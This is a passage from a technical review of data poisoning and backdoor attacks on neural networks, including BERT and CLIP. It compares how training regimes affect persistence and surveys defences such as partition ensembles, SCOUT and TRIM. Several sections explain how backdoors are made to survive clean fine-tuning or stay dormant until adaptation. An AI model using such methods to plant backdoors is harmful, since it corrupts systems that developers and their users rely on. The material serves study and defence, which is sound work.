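Pretraining greatly reduced the harm from poisoning, and freezing the pretrained network so that only the last layer was trained reduced it further. A network that learns its features from poisoned images can learn ones that depend on the noise, but a frozen network's features were learned beforehand, and many of them presumably don't respond to it. Last-layer training was the least accurate option on clean data, so the developer gives up 2 to 5 points of accuracy for this robustness.

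Lu and colleagues copied the results for training from scratch from an earlier paper, so the two sets of results may differ in more than the training regime. The ResNet-18 comparison is somewhat artificial, because the developer had already pretrained the model on clean copies of the same images. The ImageNet comparison does not have that problem, and its differences are far too large for minor details to explain. But the attacker alters every example, so the result is weak evidence about attacks that alter only a few.

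### Which regime helps the attacker

Training only the last layer makes targeted attacks easier for an attacker who knows the network. Feature collision attacks provide a nearly matched test of this, and the geometry of the fixed features explains the result. Full fine-tuning lets the features change but still starts from a network the attacker knows, and attacks with 50 poisoned images could still succeed more than half the time. There is much less evidence comparing full fine-tuning with training from scratch, because Shafahi and colleagues did not test training from scratch and the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues does not include full fine-tuning.

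Subpopulation attacks usually do more damage when all the layers of a pretrained network are updated than when only the last few are, at least when the attacker only flips labels. The experiments of Jagielski and colleagues do not show whether starting from pretrained weights makes a network more or less vulnerable than training the same architecture from scratch. The theory discussed earlier supports either answer, because features that speed up learning from a subgroup's poisoned examples also speed up learning from its clean ones.

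Pretrained features mostly help the defender against availability attacks. The strongest evidence comes from attacks that poison the entire training set. Lu and colleagues found that realistic poison did limited damage to frozen networks when the attacker controlled only a small share of the data, but they did not run the same attack on matching networks trained from scratch, and their comparison with earlier work is indirect.

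The evidence is least settled for backdoors. In the benchmark, neither backdoor succeeded more than 10% of the time in any regime, which is too low to rank the regimes. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that the clean-label backdoor, in its original setup, succeeded 80% of the time on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch and only 2% on one pretrained on CIFAR-100. Transfer learning may not explain this gap, because the pretrained networks had also learned from randomly cropped and flipped images. In a separate test without transfer, normalising the images and adding those two steps reduced the same backdoor's success rate to 1%. Both backdoors also kept correct-looking labels and hid the trigger or limited its visibility. These experiments therefore do not show how a frozen network would respond to a cruder attack that stamps a visible patch on images and changes their labels, which gives training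 a much clearer signal. The response probably depends on whether the patch changes the frozen features, since a last layer cannot learn a trigger that leaves them unchanged.

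## Poison that arrives with the pretrained model

The comparisons of training regimes assumed that the pretrained network was clean, but a downloaded network may already be poisoned. Training from scratch on trusted data avoids this risk. In some attacks on pretraining, the attacker only plants examples in data that someone else will use. In others, the attacker trains or alters the network and then publishes it. Attackers have much more control in the second case, so the success rates of those attacks do not show what a few poisoned examples can do.

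### Why a new final layer leaves the backdoor in place

Suppose a poisoned network has learned to detect a trigger, and that adding the trigger to an input x shifts its features from f(x) to f(x) + v. Last-layer training keeps f fixed and fits new weights w for each class. The trigger then changes that class's score from w·f(x) to

w·f(x) + w·v.

Training on clean data adjusts w but cannot change v. Because those data don't contain the trigger, training does not directly push w to cancel the trigger's effect.

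However, the attacker may not get the class they want. If clean features never vary in the direction of v, training leaves w·v close to its random starting value, and the trigger may do little. The attack is more reliable if triggered inputs have features close to those of a class in the new task, because the new layer learns from clean examples to assign that class's label to such features.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, tested whether a backdoor could survive transfer between two sets of traffic signs. They trained a network to recognise three classes of US signs and to misclassify signs that carried a small sticker. They then kept its convolutional layers, which extract features from the image, and retrained its three fully connected layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs in five classes. This retrains more of the network than last-layer training does, but still leaves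 the feature extractor frozen. Accuracy on Swedish signs was as follows:

| Starting network | Clean signs | Signs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored, with the trigger signal amplified 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |

The backdoor survived the transfer to Swedish signs, but in a much weaker form. Before the transfer, the backdoored network had classified only 1.3% of triggered US signs correctly. Certain neurons in its last convolutional layer responded only when the trigger was present. They still did so in the Swedish network, but the retrained layers produced a wrong answer less often as a result. When Gu and colleagues amplified these neurons' output before the transfer, the backdoor caused more errors, but accuracy on clean signs also fell to about four percentage points below the backdoor-free network's.

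They also examined how developers obtained pretrained networks from the Caffe Model Zoo, a popular collection at the time. Of the entries it linked to, 22 had no checksum, a code that lets users verify a downloaded file. One network's checksum did not match the file, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned this. A matching checksum shows only that the file is the one the supplier published, so it offers no protection if the supplier is the attacker.

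### What fine-tuning every layer changes

Full fine-tuning can change the trigger detector itself, but training on clean data does not specifically aim to remove it. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, describe what one training step does to a backdoor. Let L_B be the model's error on the attacker's task, which is low when the backdoor works, and L_F its error on the developer's clean data. A step with learning rate η changes L_B by approximately

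−η ∇L_B · ∇L_F.

If the two gradients point in opposite directions, the product is negative, L_B rises and the backdoor weakens. If they are at right angles, the step has almost no effect on the backdoor, however much it improves the model on clean data. A rare trigger word also helps the attacker because it hardly ever appears in the developer's data, so training barely changes the numbers that represent it.

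Kurita and colleagues tested this by poisoning BERT-base and then fully fine-tuning it on clean data. The attacker wanted a trigger word to make the model label negative film reviews as positive, offensive posts as harmless, and spam as legitimate mail. In some tests the attacker had the developer's dataset, and in others only a similar one. The table shows success rates for the strongest version of the attack. "Harsher" fine-tuning used a learning rate 2.5 times as high and batches a quarter of the size.

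| Task | Standard, same data | Standard, similar data | Harsher, same data | Harsher, similar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 100% | 100% | 63.1% | 50.0–55.8% |
| Offensive posts | 100% | 96.7–100% | 100% | 81.7–91.3% |
| Spam | 57.8% | 60.5% | not reported | not reported |

With the same data and standard fine-tuning, the poisoned models performed almost as well on clean inputs as unpoisoned ones. The spam attack that used similar data reduced the filter's score on clean mail from 99.0 to 68.8 out of 100, so a developer would probably have noticed it. Kurita and colleagues suggest that spam was harder to attack because the messages contained such strong signs of being spam.

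They also suggest that a learning rate close to the point where training becomes unstable could defend against the attack. On film reviews, raising the learning rate alone reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 65.0%, while using smaller batches alone left it at 99.7%. But harsher fine-tuning made no difference to the attack on offensive posts when the attacker had the developer's data. It also reduced the accuracy of an unpoisoned film-review model from 92.9% to 90.9%.

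Kurita and colleagues designed this attack to withstand fine-tuning. A simpler version, which trained the network on poisoned examples without allowing for later fine-tuning, persisted less well. On film reviews, harsher fine-tuning reduced the simpler version's success to 39.5% with the same data and to between 10.3% and 25.5% with similar data. An unpoisoned model made the attacker's intended error on 6.3% of the triggered reviews. An attacker who can only plant examples in pretraining data is closer to this simpler case, so the figures in the table probably overstate how well such an attacker's backdoor would persist.

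The backdoor's position in the network may also matter. According to *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021), fine-tuning tends to remove backdoors in the higher layers of a text network, while those in the first layers survive. An attacker who can alter the weights directly would therefore have another advantage over one who only supplies data.

### A few poisoned pictures among millions

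In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, the attacker controls only a tiny part of the pretraining data. Carlini and Terzis planted pictures with false captions in a collection of 3 million captioned images, then trained CLIP models on it. With three poisoned pictures, a targeted attack made the model assign a particular photograph to the attacker's choice of 1,000 classes 40% of the time. With 15 poisoned pictures in a collection of 15 million, the targeted attack succeeded 20% of the time. A backdoor attack needed more poisoned pictures, succeeding 50% of the time with 300, or 0.01% of the smaller collection.

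These rates are for CLIP's usual method of classifying pictures by class description. Carlini and Terzis also tested last-layer training, fitting a linear classifier to the image network's features with 50,000 clean, labelled pictures. The linear classifier was vulnerable to the targeted attack exactly when the description-based one was, but the description-based one could be vulnerable to the backdoor attack even when the linear one was not.

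Carlini and Terzis did not explain this difference. The poison may have moved triggered pictures towards the features of the attacker's captions, but not close enough to real pictures of the target class. The new layer learned only from pictures, so it might have given the triggered ones a different label. If so, training only the last layer can sometimes stop an inherited backdoor from working without removing it from the network. Carlini and Terzis kept the image network frozen in both tests, so their results do not show how full fine-tuning would affect the backdoor.

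Developers may struggle to find poison by watching how a model learns from each example, although this had worked in a related setting. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) explains that, to learn the backdoor, the model must learn both the trigger and the ordinary content of the poisoned pictures, so its error on them tends to fall at about the same rate as its error on clean pictures. Research has since spread beyond captioned images, and *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (Kuniyilh and Machacy, 2026) reviews similar attacks on graph data and on models that several parties train together.

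### Backdoors that become active after fine-tuning

Testing a network before adapting it may also miss a backdoor. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) showed that an attacker can publish an image encoder, or feature extractor, whose backdoor stays dormant until a developer fine-tunes the encoder on clean data. In their experiments, the attacker controlled the published network but not the developer's data or training.

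After the developer fine-tuned a published ResNet-50 to classify satellite images, the attack success rate rose from 0.01% to 87%. The fine-tuned network classified 93% of clean images correctly. The 0.01% figure should be read with caution, because the published network had not yet learned the satellite task and was right only about 2% of the time, roughly what guessing among 45 classes would give. Still, a developer who checked only the published network would have seen no sign of the backdoor.

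Designers of earlier attacks of this kind generally assumed that the developer would freeze part of the network or use it for a very similar task. Jin and colleagues cite one attack whose success rate fell from 99% to 0% when the developer fine-tuned every layer. Full fine-tuning defeats some inherited backdoors, but developers cannot rely on it against those designed to survive it. The new attack also worked without full fine-tuning, succeeding 55% of the time in a single run with LoRA, which updated 2.5% of a ResNet-18's parameters.

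The attacker has to anticipate the kind of task and the class to target. When the attacker prepared for photographs of house numbers but the developer used handwritten digits, the trigger changed only 0.04% of predictions to the target class. The backdoor could also disappear if the developer's data contained most of the attacker's original examples with correct labels.

Jin and colleagues tried seven defences, and six failed to remove the threat reliably without making the network much less useful. Pruning, which deletes neurons that clean images rarely activate, reduced attack success on the fine-tuned ResNet-50 from 87% to 20%, but it also cut clean accuracy to 62%. Further training on clean data restored the accuracy but raised attack success back to 48%. The seventh defence, a detector built for CLIP, identified all five backdoored CLIP models, and the associated repair reduced attack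 success to about 2%. Developers therefore have reason to test the adapted network as well as the downloaded model, and to retest it after any repair and retraining.

### Comparing a network with its source

Backdoors can be easier to find in a fine-tuned network because it has a known starting point. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that tested ways of detecting backdoors in finished models. It reports that detection was significantly easier when many of the test models had been fine-tuned from one source, because an investigator could subtract the source's parameters and examine what had changed.

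A network that someone else trained from scratch has no such reference. Random starting values can also give even two clean networks very different parameters. Methods that analyse parameters were therefore better suited to fine-tuned models. Trigger inversion, which searches for an input pattern that produces the suspicious behaviour, worked better on models trained from scratch.

The comparison works only if the source is clean. Suppose a supplier's network has parameters θ + p, where p is the change that implants a backdoor, and a developer's honest fine-tuning adds t. The difference between the developer's network and its source is

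(θ + p + t) − (θ + p) = t,

which contains no trace of p. The method can therefore expose someone who downloads a well-known clean model, adds a backdoor and republishes it under a similar name, a case that TrojAI considered. It cannot expose a backdoor that was already in the well-known model. Fine-tuned networks are easier to audit for later tampering, but the audit does not remove the risk of inheriting poison.

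Reese and colleagues also found that parameter analysis became much less effective on large, complex models, where the traces of a backdoor were statistically insignificant. Trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach as models grew, though it needed more computation. Completely removing a backdoor remained an unsolved problem, even after it was detected. The programme did not cover models with more than seven billion parameters, which excludes many current language models.

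### Does persistence grow with model size?

An experiment on persistence has to measure how often the backdoor works before and after clean fine-tuning. Suppose a small model's backdoor works 40% of the time before and 20% after, and a large model's works 90% before and 45% after. The large model ends up more dangerous, but only because it learned the backdoor better in the first place, since both models kept half of the original effect.

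The evidence discussed so far does not separate these two effects. Carlini and Terzis found that larger CLIP models learned a backdoor more readily, but they did not fine-tune those models on clean data. Hu and colleagues found that, after clean post-training, attacks were more successful in larger language models than in smaller ones, which could reflect better learning, better retention or both. Kurita and colleagues used a single size of BERT in their main experiments.

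Jin and colleagues' results on several encoders do not suggest that larger ones retain backdoors better. In a test where the attacker and the developer used different collections of satellite images, the trigger changed 87% of predictions for other classes to the target class on ResNet-50, and 49% on the CLIP encoder, which has more than three times as many parameters. The two networks also differ in design and pretraining, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of size. Jin and colleagues suggest that CLIP's features change more during clean fine-tuning.

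A larger model might be more or less likely to keep a backdoor through fine-tuning, but the theoretical arguments for both are conjectures. In the formula that Kurita and colleagues use, clean training weakens a backdoor only when its gradient opposes the backdoor's. Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of around 1/√d, which is 0.001 for a million parameters and 0.0001 for 100 million. Fine-tuning might therefore disturb a backdoor less in a larger network. But real gradients are not random, and their lengths and the best learning rate also change with model size. A larger model may also overwrite the backdoor sooner if it learns more from each clean example, as Bowen and colleagues suggest larger language models do from poisoned ones.

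## Defences that rely on model size or on training fewer parameters

If extra capacity helps an attacker, a developer can try reducing it. The simplest way is to choose a smaller network. The developer can also keep the same network but limit how closely it fits the training data, or train only a few of its parameters. Other defences keep the final model the same size and use additional models to outvote, detect or absorb the poison.

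### Choosing a smaller model

The case for using a smaller model as a defence has three premises: larger models are more vulnerable to the attack in question, the smaller model is accurate enough for every group of users, and the attacker does not adapt.

Smaller models are less vulnerable to poisoning only in some settings. Among BERT-class models, the smallest took less damage when most of the labels in a mid-sized subgroup were wrong, but it took more damage in the largest subgroups when most labels were still right. In the language-model experiments of Sun and colleagues, size had no consistent effect. A developer who doesn't know the attacker's plan can't be sure that a smaller model will help.

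The second premise concerns accuracy. A smaller model can lose less accuracy to an attack and still be the less accurate model afterwards, because it started lower. Let a be a model's clean accuracy on a subgroup and d the target damage. If an attack on that subgroup happens with probability p, the model's expected accuracy there is a − pd. When the larger model has both the higher accuracy and the higher damage, the smaller one is the better choice for the subgroup only if p is greater than

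(a_large − a_small) / (d_large − d_small).

The table shows the results of applying this formula to the label-flipping attacks of Jagielski and colleagues, using the average damage over the five worst-hit clusters. Like the earlier estimate for faces, the calculation assumes the attacked clusters had the model's overall clean accuracy before the attack.

| Lower-capacity and higher-capacity option | Gap in clean accuracy | Break-even probability at α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
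|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: small convolutional network, VGG-16 | 6.0 points | 46% | 21% | 41% |
| UTKFace: last-layer training, full fine-tuning | 11.7 points | 78% | 46% | never |
| IMDB: partly trained BERT, fully trained BERT | 2.4 points | never | 24% | 10% |

"Never" means that the higher-capacity option stays more accurate even if the attack is certain. Only the CIFAR-10 row compares networks of different sizes, and those two also differ in pretraining. At α = 1, the small network is better for the targeted cluster if the chance of an attack on it is above about one in five, which is higher than most developers would estimate for any one cluster.

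The calculation also leaves out test images outside the cluster. On 10,000 test images, the small CIFAR-10 network makes about 600 more errors than VGG-16 before any attack. A cluster contains about 100 of those images, so VGG-16's extra target damage at α = 1 is about 29 errors. VGG-16 therefore makes fewer errors in total, though a developer might still prefer the small network if errors in the targeted group matter far more than errors elsewhere.

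Reducing a model's capacity can also harm minority groups even without an attacker. Gupta and colleagues cite work by Hooker and colleagues on pruning, which shrinks a trained network by removing some of its parameters. Pruning preserved overall accuracy but disproportionately affected unusual examples, and the disparity grew with more aggressive pruning. A developer who compares only overall accuracy could therefore miss this harm.

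A small model also does not reliably protect such groups from poisoning. Jagielski and colleagues attacked a network with only ten hidden nodes that predicted income from census data. At α = 2, its accuracy on Black women whose education ended with high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7%. In the last-layer model for faces, the easiest group to attack was people over 60 in a category that covers Latino and Middle Eastern faces, where accuracy fell from 100% to 60%. The damage to that group was the same at all three values of α, which suggests that the group had very few test images, so the exact figure is unreliable.

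The third premise is that the attacker does not adapt. The simplest adaptation is to flip more labels. In mid-sized subgroups of online comments, flipping a third of the labels caused an average target damage of 0.195 in DistilBERT. Flipping half caused damage of 0.210 in BERT Tiny and 0.394 in DistilBERT. With two thirds flipped, damage in BERT Tiny reached only 0.272. The attacker had to flip more labels to cause similar damage in the smaller model, which also limited the harm within the range that Gupta and colleagues tested.

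An attacker could also adapt in other ways that remove that advantage. They could target a very large subgroup, where the attack harmed BERT Tiny as much as the other models. With images, they could optimise the pixels as well as flip the labels. In the experiments on faces, last-layer training looked worse than full fine-tuning under this kind of attack. The developer has to choose a model before training, and an attacker who learns of the choice can prepare for it.

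### Regularisation and early stopping

Regularisation of strength λ limits capacity without changing the network. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2023) studies how the choice of λ affects availability attacks. The attacker knows the training data, the model and the defence, and places poisoned examples where they will raise the overall error most.

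Earlier studies usually fixed λ in advance. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues instead let the developer choose the λ whose model, trained on the possibly poisoned data, has the lowest loss on a small trusted dataset. The best λ may change whenever the attacker changes the poison, so an analysis that holds λ constant exaggerates what the attacker can achieve.

The experiments tested logistic regression and neural networks on images of digits, clothes and everyday objects. A fixed λ that was too high made the model underfit, which lowered its accuracy even without an attack, while one that was too low left it vulnerable to the attack. The developer could avoid both problems by using the trusted data to choose λ, and the chosen value rose with the number of poisoned examples. In neural networks, the attack could affect the later layers more, and giving each layer its own λ sometimes helped.

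Choosing λ with trusted examples sacrifices less accuracy but makes data collection more work, because someone has to verify the examples. It also works better against availability attacks than against subpopulation attacks. If only six of 1,000 trusted examples come from the targeted subgroup, a target damage of 0.50 adds about three errors, too few to change the choice of λ. A developer with enough trusted examples of every subgroup could tune λ against a subpopulation attack, but could also detect the attack directly by measuring accuracy on each subgroup.

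Regularisation may also interfere with other defences. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues cite experiments by Koh and colleagues on a linear SVM, in which stronger regularisation sometimes seemed to make outlier detectors less effective. The two groups assumed different attackers, so their results do not contradict each other, but developers should still test defences together instead of assuming that the benefits add up.

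Early stopping limits capacity by ending training before the network fits every example. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, who proved that early stopping makes certain large networks robust to label noise. Intuitively, a network learns patterns shared by many examples before it learns exceptions, so scattered wrong labels have little influence early in training. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024) cites a related proposal by Zhu, Qin and colleagues, who described "moderate-fitting" as a natural defence against backdoors in pretrained language models.

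Wrong labels concentrated in one subgroup form a shared pattern. Early stopping could still help against them if the network at first classifies the subgroup like its correctly labelled neighbours. But if a subgroup's correct labels differ from those of its neighbours, stopping early would prevent the network from learning the difference. Accuracy would then fall on unusual groups, as it does with pruning.

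### Low-rank fine-tuning

LoRA freezes a layer's weight matrix W, trains only two thin matrices, B and A, and adds their product BA to W. If the layer has 768 inputs and 768 outputs, W has 589,824 entries. With a rank of 16, A has 16 rows and B has 16 columns, and together they have 24,576 entries, about 4% as many.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, conclude that the answer depends on the attack. They find LoRA more robust than full fine-tuning to backdoors but less robust to untargeted poisoning, which lowers overall performance. Their analysis uses the neural tangent kernel, which measures how strongly a training step on one input changes the output for another. If a layer receives the vectors h and h′ for two inputs, training that layer in full contributes

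h · h′

to the kernel, while LoRA contributes

(Ah) · (Ah′).

With a rank of 16, LoRA's matrix A compresses the layer's input h from 768 numbers to 16, which removes many of the differences between inputs. If a trigger changes h mainly in directions that A discards, LoRA can learn little about the trigger from that layer's input. Liang and colleagues prove that, under the usual settings, two measures of the complexity of the functions a model can fit are never higher for LoRA than for full fine-tuning.

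Liang and colleagues attribute LoRA's weakness against untargeted poisoning to the same simplicity. A model that cannot fit wrong labels as isolated exceptions may have to change its general rule to fit them, which lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs. They report that experiments at various poisoning rates agreed with both predictions.

The idealised theory assumes infinitely wide networks and compares cases in which LoRA and full fine-tuning differ in only one layer. LoRA at full rank with suitably chosen starting values behaves like full fine-tuning, so the theory treats low rank as a matter of degree. The reduced kernel affects both clean and poisoned examples. With a rank of 16, a width of 768 and the standard starting values for A, (Ah) · (Ah′) is on average less than 1% of h · h′. Some of the apparent robustness to backdoors may therefore reflect slower learning in general, and a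 developer who raises the learning rate to compensate could lose that robustness.

In *SCOUT*, Afane, Satyam and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small text classifiers on poisoned data, using both LoRA at rank 16 and full fine-tuning. Clean accuracy was on average 6.3 percentage points higher with full fine-tuning. On a task of diagnosing 22 medical conditions from descriptions of symptoms, it was 82.3% with LoRA and 86.3% with full fine-tuning. They report that backdoors also succeeded more often after full fine-tuning, but give no success rates for this comparison, so readers can't weigh the accuracy lost with LoRA against the security gained.

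Their main experiments suggest that LoRA gave little extra protection over full fine-tuning against the attacks they used. These experiments trained models with LoRA on data that was 5% to 10% poisoned, and covered 24 combinations of dataset, attack and model. Without any further defence, the backdoor succeeded more than 90% of the time in 18 of the combinations, so full fine-tuning could hardly have made most of these attacks more effective. The lowest success rate was 55%. LoRA might make a larger difference when poison is scarce or the trigger is subtle, but a developer can't rely on it to stop an ordinary backdoor at these poisoning rates.

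### Voting among models trained on separate data

A partition ensemble limits how many models each poisoned example can influence. Wang and colleagues describe the basic version, Deep Partition Aggregation, which works as follows:

1. A fixed rule assigns every training example to one of, say, 250 parts. The rule looks only at the example and its label.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each part.
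3. For a new input, each model votes for a class, and the class with the most votes wins.

An attacker who adds one poisoned example changes one part of the data, and therefore at most one model and one vote. Suppose that 150 of the 250 models vote for the right class, 60 for the runner-up and 40 for other classes. At worst, each poisoned example switches one vote from the right class to the runner-up, so 45 examples would tie the two classes at 105 votes each. Ties go to the class with the lower number. The attacker therefore needs at least 45 poisoned examples to overturn the result if the runner-up has the lower number, and at least 46 otherwise.

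The guarantee holds whatever poison the attacker designs, because the calculation assumes the attacker completely controls every affected model. It also applies to inputs with a trigger, provided that models trained on clean data would classify the triggered input correctly by the same margin. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, one removal and one insertion, because the altered version may go to a different part. In the example above, the ensemble is certain to withstand 22 altered examples, but 23 could defeat it. Flipping a label also counts as two changes, because the rule that assigns examples to parts uses the label.

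The disadvantage is that each model learns from very little data. When the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images are split into 250 parts, each model is trained on only 200. Using fewer parts makes each model more accurate but reduces the number of votes, and so the lead an attacker has to overcome. The developer also has to run all 250 models for every prediction.

Models that learn from less data ease this trade-off, as the Lethal Dose Conjecture suggests. Wang and colleagues trained the models with stronger data augmentation, which shows a network altered versions of each image. The models reached about the same accuracy with half the data on CIFAR-10, and with a quarter to a third of the data on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. The developer can then divide the data into more parts without making each model less accurate. If 500 models split their votes in the same proportions as in the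 example, the count is 300 to 120, and the attacker needs about 90 poisoned examples instead of 45.

The measured gains matched this reasoning. At similar accuracy, the number of changes that the ensemble provably withstood roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on GTSRB. Wang and colleagues credit the augmentation, but they also lowered the learning rate, used smaller batches and trained for 600 or 1,000 passes through the data instead of 200, so some of the improvement may come from those changes. On CIFAR-10, augmentations designed for ImageNet gave similar results to those designed for CIFAR-10, so the gain did not depend on tailoring the augmentations to the dataset.

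Good features can also make an ensemble more robust to poisoning. Nearest-neighbour defences had withstood more poison than partition ensembles when the developer was willing to accept low accuracy. The nearest-neighbour defences compared images using a hand-designed description of the edges in each picture, which poisoned training data cannot alter because it is fixed in advance. When Wang and colleagues gave the models in their ensemble the same description, the ensemble became about as robust as the nearest-neighbour defences.

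A frozen pretrained network could supply better features and would be just as unaffected by poison in the task data. But all the models in the ensemble would share any flaws from the network's pretraining. The guarantee covers only changes to the task data, and a single backdoored network could change all 250 votes. Pretrained features therefore strengthen the ensemble only if the developer has good reason to trust their source.

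Partition ensembles also depend much less than a single large model on the labels of rare subgroups. If a subgroup has 20 training examples, at most 20 of the 250 models are trained on any of them, and the others have to classify the subgroup from neighbouring examples. Wrong labels in the subgroup therefore have little influence on the vote, but so do correct ones. If the subgroup differs from its neighbours, the ensemble will probably misclassify it even without an attacker, and a guarantee that poison won't change that wrong prediction is useless.

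### Small models that find or absorb poison

A developer can also use a small model to clean the data before training a larger one. Afane and colleagues propose SCOUT, a defence that looks for trigger words. It trains a small "probe" model on part of the poisoned data, then removes one word at a time from each text in the class that the attacker wants the model to output and measures how much the probe's score for that class drops. SCOUT averages each word's drops over all the texts that contain it and flags the words with the highest averages. It then deletes every text in the class that contains a flagged word, discards the probe and trains the final model on the remaining data.

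The extra work added between 19% and 32% to training time. The table shows results for DistilBERT on short film reviews, averaged over poisoning rates of 5%, 8% and 10%:

| Trigger | Attack success without defence | With SCOUT | Clean accuracy without defence | With SCOUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 96.2% | 14.8% | 89.8% | 89.7% |
| A fixed sentence | 97.8% | 26.8% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| A sentence structure | 98.9% | 56.3% | 79.2% | 79.0% |
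| Biblical style | 98.4% | 41.6% | 89.6% | 89.0% |

SCOUT barely reduced accuracy here and worked best when the trigger was a word. It worked less well when the trigger was a structure or style spread over the whole text, presumably because no single word produces the effect. Using it also requires knowing which class the attacker is targeting. SCOUT flags a fixed share of words whether or not the data contain poison, so on clean data it would delete texts that contain ordinary but informative words.

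The probe is useful only if it learns the backdoor. This conflicts with the idea that small models are safer, because a small model that resisted the poison would fail to detect it. The subpopulation attack on harmless comments that mention Buddhists barely affected BERT Tiny, so a probe of that size might have missed the poison that ruined BERT Medium's performance on those comments.

Other defences use a weak model to absorb the poison during training. *From Shortcuts to Triggers* (2023) trains a main model together with a "trigger-only" model, whose capacity the developer deliberately limits. The method multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each class and trains them to make the product match the label. Suppose the trigger-only model has learned to give the attacker's class a probability of 0.99 whenever it sees the trigger, while the main model is undecided between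 two classes. In the simplest version, the combined probability is

(0.99 × 0.5) / (0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5) = 0.99.

The error on this poisoned example is already tiny, so the pressure on the main model to learn the trigger is about 50 times weaker than if it were training alone. On a clean example, the trigger-only model should not strongly favour any class, so the main model has to learn the task itself. The developer then uses only the main model.

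*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* applies a similar idea inside one image network. It adds a parallel branch where the backdoor is easier to learn, and removes it after training. The method needs no additional clean data.

These defences assume that a backdoor is easier to learn than the task, so a weak model or a short branch will learn it first. Cinà and colleagues' explanation for the success of regularisation assumes the opposite, that the backdoor is harder to learn. Each assumption may be right for some attacks. A conspicuous trigger in 10% of the data is easy to learn, and a faint one in 0.1% may be hard. But a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which assumption applies, and a defence built on the wrong one could fail.

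Flipped labels in a subgroup don't fit the first assumption well. To learn them, a model has to recognise the subgroup and override what it has learned from similar inputs, which is harder than responding to an unusual word or patch. A weak model probably wouldn't learn the flipped labels, so the main model could still learn them.

### How standard defences fare against subpopulation attacks

Jagielski and colleagues tested four existing defences against their subpopulation attacks. Two of these, TRIM and SEVER, come from research on availability attacks. TRIM deletes the examples that the model fits worst, and SEVER deletes those whose gradients pull the parameters in unusual directions. The researchers gave both methods an advantage by supplying the exact number of poisoned examples.

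They ran TRIM and SEVER on the last-layer model for faces, using the four subgroups that had suffered most at each value of α. Average target damage was:

| α | No defence | TRIM | SEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.130 | 0.023 | 0.045 |
| 1 | 0.190 | 0.138 | 0.093 |
| 2 | 0.330 | 0.123 | 0.175 |

On average, both defences helped, but the results varied widely between subgroups. At α = 2, TRIM reduced the damage in one subgroup from 0.48 to −0.02, so the defended model was slightly more accurate than the clean one. In another, damage rose from 0.24 to 0.26. The averages probably also overstate the benefit of both defences, because Jagielski and colleagues picked the subgroups with the most damage in the undefended run. Some of that damage would have been due to chance and would not recur in a second run, even without a defence.

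The other two defences come from research on backdoors and look for unusual groups of examples in the network's internal features. Activation clustering divides the examples into clusters and removes suspicious ones. Spectral signatures gives each example an outlier score and removes those with the highest scores. The researchers tested each on the worst-hit subgroup:

| Model and attack | Defence | Share of poison removed | Share of all training data removed | Target damage before | After |
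|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, last-layer training, α = 1 | Activation clustering | 100% | 25.7% | 0.222 | 0.188 |
| Faces, last-layer training, α = 1 | Spectral signatures | 45.0% | 15% | 0.222 | 0.290 |
| Film reviews, full fine-tuning, α = 2 | Activation clustering | 44.7% | 31.1% | 0.506 | 0.477 |
| Film reviews, full fine-tuning, α = 2 | Spectral signatures | 13.3% | 15% | 0.506 | 0.517 |

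On the film reviews, spectral signatures removed slightly less of the poison than deleting 15% of the data at random would, which is about 15%. Activation clustering removed all of the few dozen poisoned faces, but it deleted about 1,800 of the 7,000 training images to do so. The subgroup was still almost as badly affected, and accuracy on everyone else fell by 3.8 percentage points. Removing the poison is therefore not enough if the defence also removes genuine examples that the model needs.

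A model's capacity could affect how well TRIM works. If the model treats a subgroup separately and most of the subgroup's labels are wrong, TRIM tends to delete the genuine examples, as it did in the artificial dataset described earlier. A more rigid model's predictions for the subgroup depend partly on correctly labelled neighbours, which may keep the loss on the poisoned examples high enough for TRIM to find them.

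The existing tests do not settle whether this works. TRIM and SEVER were tested against the face attacks only on the last-layer model. On the film reviews, Jagielski and colleagues ran TRIM on both versions of BERT at α = 2. It reduced target damage by about 8% in the fully trained version and did not reduce it in the partly trained one. But the partly trained version had lost little accuracy in most of its worst-hit clusters, so TRIM had little damage to repair.

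A developer could instead train a rigid model and a flexible one on the same data and look for subgroups on which they disagree. In the example of the comments about Buddhists, BERT Tiny and BERT Medium would have disagreed sharply. However, the models would also disagree on a genuine minority whose correct labels differ from those of similar examples, and always using the rigid model's predictions would reduce accuracy on that group. Someone would therefore still have to check a sample of the subgroup's labels to find out which model was right.
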